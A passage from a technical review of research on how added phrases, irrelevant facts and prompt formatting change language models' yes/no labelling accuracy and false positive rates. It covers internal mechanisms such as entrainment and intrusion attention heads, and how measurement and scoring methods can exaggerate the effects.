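A user could try to reduce false positives by telling the model that they are worse than false negatives. Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025), in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, tested this with two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. The models had to decide whether a sentence was grammatical and, in a separate task, whether the summary of a clinical study supported a claim. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that wrongly choosing the positive label had worse consequences than wrongly choosing the negative one, or the reverse.

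The table shows recall followed by the false positive rate. The false positive rates are approximate because they are calculated from the reported precision, recall and accuracy.

| Model and task | No addition | "False positives are worse" | "False negatives are worse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, grammar | 88%, 19% | 89%, 20% | 93%, 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini, clinical claims | 75%, 14% | 74%, 13% | 75%, 14% |
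| Llama-3.2-3B, grammar | 55%, 19% | 46%, 33% | 66%, 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, clinical claims | 98%, 68% | 93%, 73% | 98%, 73% |

The warning about false positives did not work. In three of the four rows, the false positive rate was higher with the warning, although a change of one or two points could be due to chance. The warning about false negatives worked as intended for GPT-4o-mini on grammar, where d′ stayed close to 2 and the threshold fell, but it made no difference for the same model on clinical claims.

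Llama-3.2-3B is an exception to the pattern of stable discriminability. On grammar, its d′ fell from about 1.0 to 0.3 with the warning about false positives and to 0.4 with the warning about false negatives, possibly because the warnings' comparison between two kinds of wrong guess is hard for a model of this size to follow.

In the vulnerability experiment, the statement about delays also warned against false positives, and this warning had a strong effect. Compared with the neutral prompt, it lowered LLaMA 3.3's false positive rate from 49% to 7% and its recall from 52% to 11%. The results may differ because this statement described a concrete outcome, whereas Yoon and colleagues compared two abstract mistakes. The models and tasks also differed, so testing this explanation would require using both wordings on the same items.

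### Irrelevant facts and rhetorical style in psychiatric prompts

Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, added irrelevant facts to patient descriptions instead of changing the instructions. They invented 50 psychiatric patients, each with 15 clinically relevant features, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, LLaMA 3.3 and GPT-4o mini to score each patient's risk of hospitalisation. They then added facts such as eye colour, favourite season and whether the patient liked chocolate, five at a time, up to 50.

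The researchers also wrote the request in four styles. One was neutral, one asked for strict causal logic, one stressed the human consequences and one asked the model to act as a clinical expert. They ran every combination five times, for a total of 44,000 responses. They measured the absolute difference between a patient's average scores with and without the added facts.

Scores generally moved further from the baseline as the researchers added more facts. This trend was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt style, or eight after the paper's correction for multiple tests, which is less uniform than the abstract suggests. For GPT-4o mini, it was significant in all four styles. For Gemini, it was significant only with the prompt about human consequences, and only before the correction. Averaged over the models, scores were least stable with the logical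 style and most stable with the clinical one.

The first five facts produced the largest single change, and Panda and colleagues conclude that even a little irrelevant information can disturb a score. Random variation could explain some of that jump. A model's answers vary from run to run, so two averages of five runs will usually differ even when the added facts have no effect. Measured as an absolute difference, this variation looks like instability. A second set of five runs without added facts would show how much of the jump was noise.

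Some of the "insignificant" facts may also matter, such as exercise and relationship status, which a psychiatrist could reasonably consider. The relevance of others is harder to defend. When the researchers asked the models how much each feature had contributed, one response added 0.5 to the risk because the patient had a driving licence, and another subtracted 0.2 for donating blood. These explanations may not describe how the models reached their scores.

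The audit shows that answers change, but it does not show that false positives rise. The invented patients had no true outcomes to compare with the scores, and the absolute difference does not indicate whether risk went up or down. A hospital that flagged every patient above a fixed score could see more false positives, fewer, or about the same number.

### Default leanings towards yes or no

An added phrase moves a threshold that may already favour one answer. *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, which paired each true statement about a passage with a false one, reported these error rates for 2,290 questions:

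| Model | True statements rejected | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 18% |

These 2024 results exclude responses that gave no clear answer, which were common for Mistral.

Rewording the material could strengthen a model's bias towards answering "false". When GPT-4 first rewrote the passage and the question, it rejected 45% of true statements instead of 26% and accepted 10% of false ones instead of 18%. Its ability to tell true statements from false ones, measured by d′, fell only slightly, from about 1.6 to 1.4. The same procedure made GPT-3.5 reject fewer true statements, so the effect of rewriting differed between the two models. *Large Language Models are Skeptics* notes that GPT-4's rewriting sometimes returned no relevant information, so it did not always change only the wording.

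*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models for acquiescence, the human tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, which one estimate puts at about 10% in surveys. Across 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts in three languages, the models instead favoured "no" in English.

A newer test found that some models lean towards "yes" and others towards "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models short problems about likelihood. For example, if someone might be at a party, it does not follow that they probably will be. The researchers compared each model's accuracy on questions whose right answer was "yes" with its accuracy on those whose right answer was "no". By this measure, 15 models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". Only nine scored above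 50% on both kinds of question. The researchers turned off or reduced step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the models might do better in ordinary use.

Even models from the same company differed in how readily they said yes. On questions without a negation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99% of valid conclusions but also 35% of invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 89% of valid conclusions and 13% of invalid ones, which puts its threshold for saying yes close to the middle. GPT-5.4-mini clearly leaned towards "no", accepting 67% and 11%. The same added phrase could therefore reduce total errors in one model and increase them in another, even if it moved both thresholds by the same amount.

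The wording of a question can affect a model's answer more than its usual tendency to say "yes" or "no". Hasan and colleagues compared questions beginning "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid" with otherwise identical questions beginning "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid". Switching to the "not" wording raised Opus 4.7's share of "yes" answers from 10% to 66% and lowered its accuracy from 78% to 21%. Most of the new "yes" answers were wrong by the rules of logic. But people often use "Is it not correct that…?" to invite agreement, so a model's "yes" may mean that the conclusion is correct rather than incorrect.

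## How added text reaches the answer inside the network

An added sentence can change a model's answer only by changing the numbers the model uses to compute that answer. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a long list of numbers called a vector. A stack of layers (32 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model) then updates these vectors. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later positions, and an MLP, which works on one position at a time and often adds associated information, such as words related to Germany at the position of "Germany".

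*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) explains that each position receives information only from the text to its left, and that the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. If a labelling prompt ends with "Answer:", everything relevant about the instructions and the item has to reach that last vector. A domain statement can change the vectors of the item's words only if it comes before the item, though a statement placed after the item can still change later vectors.

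The output layer turns the final vector into a logit for every possible next token. If "yes" and "no" are the only serious candidates, the probability of "yes" is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no))

where ℓ_yes and ℓ_no are the two logits. Only the gap between them matters, so a phrase that raises both by the same amount has no effect. Most research on these internal processes has measured the logit of a correct answer such as "Berlin" instead of this gap.

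### Words in the prompt become likelier outputs

A word that appears anywhere in a prompt becomes a more likely output, even if it has nothing to do with the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named this effect contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They gave GPT-2 XL and four Llama models factual prompts such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", with and without a short text in front. The text was a statement about a similar fact, an unrelated statement ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa"), a false statement or a single random word such as "Promotion".

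The distracting word became more probable in every model. Its probability was typically between 0.001% and 0.1% without the added text, which could multiply it by 10 to 100. Even a hundredfold rise brings such a word to at most 10%, so entrainment often leaves the answer unchanged. On questions about capital cities, a distracting statement moved the wrong capital from an average rank of 1,757 to about 38 among Llama-3.1-8B's possible next tokens, but the right capital stayed first.

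Earlier research had found attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "B" followed "A" earlier in the text, these heads promote "B" after the next "A". Entrainment occurs even without a repeated "A". To find the heads behind it, Niu and colleagues attached an on-off switch to each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. They trained the switches to favour the right token over the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible. For capital cities, the search selected 36 heads. With those heads off, the wrong capital's average rank fell back to 1,290, and accuracy at arithmetic, spelling correction and translation dropped by at most 3 percentage points. Other kinds of fact needed different sets of 30 to 110 heads.

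Larger models can be more or less prone to entrainment, depending on the added text. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested older Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. A false statement raised the wrong answer's logit by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest, while the boost from a random word grew from 0.82 to 1.97. Their fitted curve implies that the boost from a true but unrelated statement, the closest of their cases to an irrelevant detail, grew by about half over the same range.

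Instruction training makes entrainment less harmful. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured how much more likely a model is to repeat a whole sentence when it appears in the prompt. Adding a true statement about a different fact to the prompt cut accuracy from 79.4% to 44.7% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 79.2% to 73.0% in the instruction-trained version. People mostly use instruction-trained models for labelling, so results from base models probably overstate the problem.

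Liu and Chu also found heads that contribute to entrainment across many kinds of fact. The average token in a repeated sentence was initially about 7.5 times as likely as it was without the sentence in the prompt. Switching off these heads, which make up 2% to 4% of the total, reduced that to about three times.

Entrainment gives little reason to expect extra "yes" answers from "Use common sense" or "These are product listings". Neither phrase contains "yes" or "no", and an instruction to "answer yes or no" already contains both.

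### How "Computers are useful" weakens "Berlin"

Entrainment can make "Berlin" less probable simply by making other words more probable, since all the probabilities must add up to one. A study from November 2026 found that the logit of the right answer can also fall. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, give these figures for "The capital of Germany is":

| Text placed in front | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
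|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |

If the other logits stay the same, lowering the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1 divides its odds by three. A model that gave "Berlin" a probability of 90% would then give it 75% and still answer correctly.

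The researchers traced the effect in five open base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. Averaged over many facts, a short unrelated statement lowered the correct token's logit by 0.38 to 1.45 in four models but raised it by 0.52 in Qwen2.5-7B. Unrelated passages of about 100 tokens lowered it in all five.

In the first step, enrichment, MLPs add associated information at the positions of "Germany" and "Computers". Adding the sentence about computers left the enrichment of "Germany" effectively unchanged, so missing information about Germany does not explain why "Berlin" loses support.

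Some attention heads then copy the irrelevant tokens to the final position. To test this, Kukreja and colleagues held a head's attention weights fixed and replaced the information it received from one earlier word with information from another. The head's output moved towards the replacement word. The researchers call this copying "parroting" because some of it survives without a repeated cue, although removing the cue reduced it to 7–26% of its original strength.

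Other heads, in the middle layers, respond mostly to words that fit the question. They gave unrelated text about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for the right answer in a sentence about the same relation. These heads largely filter out the sentence about computers, but "Berlin" still loses support in other parts of the network.

To find where, the researchers gave each head an intrusion score:

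s(h) = (1/N) Σ aᵢ(h) · max(0, Dᵢ(h, without) − Dᵢ(h, with))

The sum runs over N prompts. For each prompt i, aᵢ(h) is the share of head h's attention that goes from the final position to the irrelevant text. Dᵢ is how strongly the head's output supports the right token, measured without and with that text. Suppose 30% of a head's attention goes to the irrelevant text, and its support for "Berlin" falls from 0.8 to 0.5 when the text is added. That prompt contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If 2% of the head's attention went to the text, the same loss would contribute 0.006. The researchers call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

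Support for the right answer, "Berlin", fell because the heads contributed less from the rest of the prompt, not because the copied word "Computers" pushed directly against it. The researchers split each head's output into the part from the irrelevant text and the part from everything else. The irrelevant part promoted distracting words but had almost no direct effect on the right answer. In GPT-2 XL, the selected heads' combined support for the right answer fell by 2.95, of which the irrelevant text directly supplied only 0.04.

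A head's attention weights add up to one, so attention to added text reduces attention to something else. In Llama and Mistral, nearly all of it came from the start-of-text marker rather than from words in the question. The loss of support in those models therefore probably comes more from changes in the vectors than from attention taken from the question.

Much of the loss also disappeared when the researchers compared irrelevant text with neutral filler of the same length instead of with no added text. Some of the harm seems to come from adding text, regardless of its content.

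### Masking the intrusion heads

Kukreja and colleagues tested whether blocking these heads would restore accuracy. In each model, they blocked attention from the final position to the added context in about ten heads, or 1% of the total. They chose the heads using factual questions, excluded those most involved in retrieving useful context, and then blocked the same heads on four other tasks with distracting text. Two were school mathematics, one was answering questions from encyclopedia passages, and one was answering biomedical questions from research abstracts. They ran these tests on all the models except GPT-2 XL.

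Masking recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. For comparison, the researchers ran the model without the distracting text and copied the resulting final-position vector into the distracted run. This "oracle" replacement recovered 97.6%.

The oracle result is less informative than it looks. In three of the four models, the replacement came at layer 30 of 32, where the final vector already largely determines the next token. The replacement also requires a run on the clean prompt, which would give the undistracted answer anyway.

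The 57% average is also uncertain. It includes a 63.3% recovery on the biomedical task, but an appendix that compares the methods under matching conditions gives 45.3%. Using 45.3% would lower the average to about 52%.

It is also unclear why masking works. On factual prompts, short irrelevant statements lowered the correct token's logit in Llama by 1.45, and masking ten heads raised it by only about 0.01. That increase is too small to explain much of the recovered accuracy, unless masking raises the logit much more on the other tasks.

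The biomedical task, PubMedQA, is the closest of the four to labelling because its answers are "yes", "no" or "maybe". These are the accuracies with four irrelevant abstracts:

| Model | No irrelevant abstracts | Four irrelevant abstracts | Four, with ten heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 60% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 58% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 44% | 70% |

With two irrelevant abstracts, masking raised Llama's accuracy by 4 points but did not help the other models. The results do not show how many of the additional errors were false "yes" answers. An irrelevant abstract is also much longer than a phrase such as "use common sense".

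The intrusion heads and the entrainment heads are different sets. None of the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B was among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. Two sets of these sizes chosen at random would share less than one head on average, so the lack of overlap doesn't show that a head can't do both jobs.

The accuracy results for masking come from base models, and the heads may also differ in the models that people use for labelling. When the researchers repeated the selection in the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, six of the ten heads were the same as in the base version.

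### Prompt changes as movements of a vector

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu set aside individual heads and treat the model as a mathematical function. Its input is a vector h that represents the prompt, and its output is the log probability of a particular next token y, usually the right answer. Two prompts with the same meaning give two vectors, h₀ and h₁. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line, relates the difference in output to the difference in input:

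log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log P(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient, ∇log P, gives the direction in which the log probability rises fastest and how steeply it rises. The size of the change therefore has an approximate upper limit:

|change in log P| ≤ ‖∇log P(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The limit on the change in log probability is the gradient's length multiplied by the distance between the two vectors. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers and the gradient were (0.3, 0.4), which has a length of 0.5. A rewording that moved the vector by (3, 4) and one that moved it by (4, −3) would both cover a distance of 5, so the limit would be 2.5 for each. The first would raise the log probability by the full 2.5, making the token about 12 times as likely. The second would have no effect, because the movement is at right angles to the gradient.

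Liu and Chu tested the account on 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, combining 12 prompt templates with 500 examples from each of five datasets. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but its product with the distance still rose. By contrast, an image classifier mostly brought pictures of the same class closer together. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they spread equivalent prompts apart.

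That contrast depends partly on how they measured distance. For the image classifier, they first scaled every vector to a length of one, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 means they did not scale the language model's vectors the same way. A transformer's vectors usually get longer from layer to layer, so the distance between two prompts' vectors can grow even if the angle between those vectors doesn't.

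The main test compared the upper limit with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how much a model's answers vary between templates. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit tended to have a higher score, but each family had only two or three models, too few to establish a trend. In another test, the researchers removed the difference between the two vectors at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. Some reduction was almost inevitable, since identical vectors lead to identical outputs unless later layers bring in differences from other positions.

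Liu and Chu also found that, on open-ended instructions, typing errors moved the vectors furthest, followed by changes in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. They did not test adding a redundant sentence. In nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in logits than the question did. This doesn't necessarily mean that templates determine the answers, because a template that raised every logit equally would add to the variation without changing any probability.

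The formula could apply to false positives if y were "yes" and the calculation kept the sign of the change. The upper limit drops the sign, so it cannot show whether a phrase makes "yes" more or less likely. The approximation is also least reliable for large movements, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that it may introduce errors.

### Splitting the score into interactions

A method published in August 2026 asks which combinations of words in an item support the answer, and whether that support survives a change in the prompt. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, begin with the score

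v = log [p / (1 − p)]

where p is the probability of the right answer. They hide different combinations of words and record the score each time. The interaction of a set of words S is the part of the score that appears only when all of those words are visible:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) v(S′)

The sum runs over every subset S′ of S, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of words in S. One of the researchers' examples is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. Suppose the score is 0 with both words hidden, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" visible and 1.5 with both visible. The interaction is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.2. All the interactions plus the score with every word hidden add up exactly to the original score.

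In another example, a model was asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made it switch from the right option to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. The interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so a combination that had supported the right answer now counted slightly against it.

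The researchers measured sensitivity by dividing the change in each important interaction by the average size of its two values, then averaging the results. Sensitivity is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction reverses its sign. In the example, it is about 0.03 for the pair and 2 for the group of four. Across 50 open models and five templates that differed only in minor formatting, sensitivity ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. When the answer changed, about half of the important interactions reversed their sign. Most of these interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

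Four factors lowered sensitivity:

- Supervised fine-tuning: almost all the instruction or chat versions had lower scores than their base models.
- Size: larger models in a series had lower scores than smaller ones.
- Architecture: dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, had lower scores than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them.
- Worked examples in the prompt: the first example usually brought the largest drop.

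All four mainly stabilised interactions between a few words. Interactions between many words were the least stable and improved the least. Some of that instability probably comes from how interactions are calculated. An interaction between two words combines four scores, while one between eight words combines 256. If changing the template shifted each score by an independent random amount, the typical error would be eight times larger for the eight-word interaction.

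The decomposition works for any function of the words, so an exact match with the model's score does not show that the model computes its answer this way. The decomposition describes where the score changed, not which components caused the change.

Lower sensitivity also doesn't imply fewer false positives, because a model can give the same wrong "yes" with every template. Worked examples lowered sensitivity here, but adding three examples doubled text-davinci-003's false positive rate in the causal-labelling experiment by Gao and colleagues.

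### From lost support to extra "yes" answers

Entrainment explains why words from the prompt become likelier outputs, and the intrusion study explains how the right answer can lose support at the same time. The Taylor expansion relates the size of a change in the output to the size of the change inside the model. The interaction method shows which parts of an item stopped supporting the answer. Any of these changes could involve associations from instruction training, but none of the four studies traced them to it.

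In a yes-or-no task, weaker support for the right answer differs from a general push towards "yes":

| Effect of the added phrase | Yes–no gap on positive items | Yes–no gap on negative items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker support for the right answer | falls | rises | lower recall, more false positives, lower d′ |
| A general push towards "yes" | rises | rises | higher recall, more false positives, similar d′ |

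Research on open models mostly concerns the first row. The experiments with cautionary wording and earlier context mostly showed the pattern in the second row, or its reverse. A loss of support for the right token cannot explain that pattern.

Evidence for an internal process that does produce it comes from models that answer questions about images. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, studied LLaVA-1.5 7B, which often answers "yes" whatever the image shows. Its late layers give much of their attention to the start marker and standing instructions, which carry little information about the question. The researchers shifted this attention to the image and the question in the last eight layers. The rates below follow from the accuracies and shares of "yes" answers that they report:

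| Test set | False positive rate, before and after | Recall, before and after | d′, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench (optical illusions, reasoning and other tasks) | 88%, 55% | 92%, 65% | 0.2, 0.3 |
| BEAF (photographs with objects edited out) | 20%, 8% | 92%, 81% | 2.2, 2.3 |

The share of "yes" answers on HallusionBench fell from 89.8% to 59.6%. On both test sets, the change in attention moved the decision threshold and hardly affected discriminability. But Chan and colleagues changed the attention directly, not by adding text to the prompt. Their result would help explain false positives from an unneeded phrase if the phrase also increased attention to uninformative tokens. They say researchers still need to test the idea in text-only models.

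An experimenter could test whether adding "use common sense" to a text-only model's prompt moves the final vector along an internal yes-no direction, and whether it does so for both positive and negative items. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) describes such a direction in models that judge whether answers are correct. Moving the models' internal vectors along it from one standard deviation below their normal position to one above raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points. The increase was only 4.3 or 2.7 points when the models answered with the letters A and B, so the direction is partly tied to the words "yes" and "no".

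Researchers may not be able to find a few attention heads that push a model toward "yes." *UniBias* (2024) reports that removing particular attention heads and MLP vectors made answers less dependent on the prompt. However, *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) finds that information about a model's preference between fixed answers is spread over many heads. Changing the heads that best predicted the preference did not consistently have more effect than changing randomly chosen ones.

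An experiment to explain the extra "yes" answers would need to measure the yes–no gap in instruction-trained models, on positive and negative items, with and without the phrase. It would also need a control with neutral text of the same length, since adding any text can weaken support for an answer. Both labels should be likely outputs before the phrase is added, because *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) found that underspecified prompts can leave them with low logits. If the phrase raised the gap on negative items, the experimenter could cancel the internal change it caused while leaving the phrase in the prompt. If the false positive rate then returned to its original level, and cancelling a random change of the same size did not have the same effect, that would be good evidence that the internal change produced the extra "yes" answers.

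## How large the effect is in current models and how much is measurement error

In early experiments, tiny changes to a prompt could cause very large changes in accuracy, though part of this effect came from how researchers scored the answers. The average accuracy of newer models varies much less, but many individual answers can change even when the average stays about the same.

### Early results

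Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence, such as a neighbour's shoe size, to school mathematics problems. Given a worked example with step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the 100 original problems but only 72.4% of the altered versions. Even with the best of the basic prompting methods, it solved every version of only 18 of the 100 problems.

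Both results make the model look more fragile than it was. The researchers chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved, so the 95% may include some lucky successes that almost any change to the text could undo. Each problem also appeared in about 40 versions. A model that had a 97% chance of solving each version, independently of the others, would solve all 40 only about 30% of the time.

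Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing, separators and capital letters. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B on one task differed by 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. The median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points across 53 tasks and several models.

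Salinas and Morstatter (*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, 2024) made small edits to prompts for 11 tasks, most of them classification tasks such as detecting toxicity or sarcasm. Adding a space to the end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers, but accuracy only fell from 78.6% to 78.4%. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero to make the answers repeatable. Later work has shown that this setting doesn't guarantee identical answers, so some of the changes may have been random.

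### Random text before benchmark questions

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, studied newer models and corrected for this kind of randomness. They generated ten 10,000-token texts of invented words made from random letters. They placed these texts before questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

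Eight models answered up to 500 questions from each benchmark. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, using each of the ten texts twice. Reasoning was off, or at its lowest level in models where it could not be turned off.

For each question i, let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy with the added text minus its accuracy without it. Instability is the average size of this change over all N questions, whether the text helped or hurt:

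instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

Worst-tail degradation is the average fall among the m questions that the text hurt most, where m is 10% of N, rounded up:

worst-tail degradation = −(1/m) Σ Δᵢ, summed over those m questions

Suppose a benchmark has ten questions:

| Question | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with the text | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | −40 |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | −10 |
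| 3 to 8 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 9 | 50% | 65% | +15 |
| 10 | 20% | 55% | +35 |

The average change is zero because the gains and losses cancel, but instability is (40 + 10 + 15 + 35) / 10 = 10 points. The worst tenth of the questions is just question 1, so worst-tail degradation is 40 points.

Chance alone also produces some instability. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, its accuracy in two sets of 20 attempts will differ by about 13 points on average, even if the prompt is unchanged. To estimate this noise, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew simulated "with text" and "without text" groups from the answers given without the text. They subtracted the average instability in these simulations from the observed figures. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the observed instability was 4.6 points and the noise was 2.2, which leaves 2.4.

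The correction is probably a little too strong. When accuracy on a question really falls by 40 points, random errors in the two directions mostly cancel, but the method still subtracts the full noise estimate. As a check, the researchers used half of the attempts to pick the worst-affected questions and the other half to measure the fall. In 31 of 32 cases, this gave a higher worst-tail degradation than the correction did.

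These are the corrected results, in percentage points, with the range over the four benchmarks:

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 to +0.6 | 1.4 to 4.9 | 4.3 to 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 to +0.4 | 2.3 to 6.2 | 7.4 to 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 to 0.0 | 1.0 to 5.6 | 5.4 to 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 to +0.2 | 1.2 to 6.9 | 4.2 to 27.4 |
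| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 to +0.6 | 2.5 to 6.6 | 15.6 to 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 to 0.0 | 2.7 to 11.3 | 12.2 to 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 to −0.2 | 0.8 to 3.6 | 3.3 to 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −2.0 to +8.5 | 3.1 to 13.6 | 10.6 to 34.4 |

GPT-5.5's average accuracy never changed by more than 0.9 points, but on GPQA its accuracy fell by 12.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Accuracy hardly changed on most questions, and the most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth together accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

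The two largest figures in the table are not typical. The instability of 13.6 points comes from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, where the random text raised average accuracy by 8.5 points, so much of that instability was a net improvement visible in the average. The worst-tail degradation of 53.2 points comes from Mistral Large 3 on the same benchmark and covers only 19 questions.

In another respect, the study may understate the effect, because each Δᵢ is an average over ten different texts. If one text helped on a question and another hurt, their effects cancelled. A real labelling prompt repeats the same added sentence for every item, and that sentence could have a larger effect than the average over ten.

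### Which questions change

Each model's answers changed on different questions. The average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Noise doesn't explain this, because each model's changes were fairly repeatable. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one half of a model's attempts had an average correlation of 0.73 with those in the other half. A true correlation of 0.30 between models would have appeared as at least 0.22.

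A tester therefore can't use one model to find the items on which another will be unstable. Looking for ambiguous questions doesn't help either, because ambiguity did not correlate with the changes. Questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong tended to show larger changes (a correlation of 0.21), but this uncertainty did not predict whether the text would help or hurt.

Even ten tokens of invented words caused some instability, which matters because "use common sense" is only a few tokens long. Longer texts generally had larger effects, although for GPT-5.5 worst-tail degradation stopped growing after 100 tokens. Length also affected which questions changed. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by ten tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. Testing with long documents may therefore be a poor way to predict which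 questions a short phrase would affect.

Reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. For GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort gave most of the benefit, and raising effort from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. Many people use these models with reasoning on, so the main results probably overstate the effect they experience.

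Training a base model to act as an assistant increased instability from 3.7 to 6.3 points in Qwen3.5-9B and from 6.7 to 8.4 points in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. This seems to conflict with Qin and colleagues' finding that such training made the interactions between words more stable. But they changed the formatting of the template instead of adding text, and they measured the model's internal score for an answer rather than its accuracy.

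The study measured correctness, not false positives, because none of the four benchmarks asks whether an item has a property.

### How scoring exaggerates sensitivity

Some reported sensitivity comes from the scoring method. Log-likelihood scoring, a common method, compares the probabilities of the possible labels as the next token, regardless of what the model would write. If a prompt leads the model to begin with "The answer is", then "A", "B", "C" and "D" all have tiny probabilities as the next token, and their order may mean little. Strict matching, another method, marks a correct answer wrong if its form is unexpected. The superfluous-instruction experiment by Suzuki and colleagues has this weakness.

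Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much the scoring matters. They gave seven models 12 versions of the prompt for each of six benchmarks. They scored the answers once with the usual automatic rules and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which saw the correct answer and judged whether the response meant the same thing.

The difference between the two scoring methods was largest for Gemma-2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on a set of school science questions. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper gives the range under this second method as 17 points, but a standard deviation of 0.5 over 12 prompts limits the range to about 2.4 points, so the true figure is probably 1.7.

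On a set of mathematics problems, the researchers found similarly low sensitivity whether they scored answers with a judge or with careful rules, using software that recognises different ways of writing the same expression. These results cast doubt on the 76-point gap found by Sclar and colleagues, who also relied mainly on label probabilities. Their gaps were even larger when they matched the start of the written answer instead, but that method is also strict about form. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) still cites the 76-point figure as evidence that trivial changes to a prompt matter.

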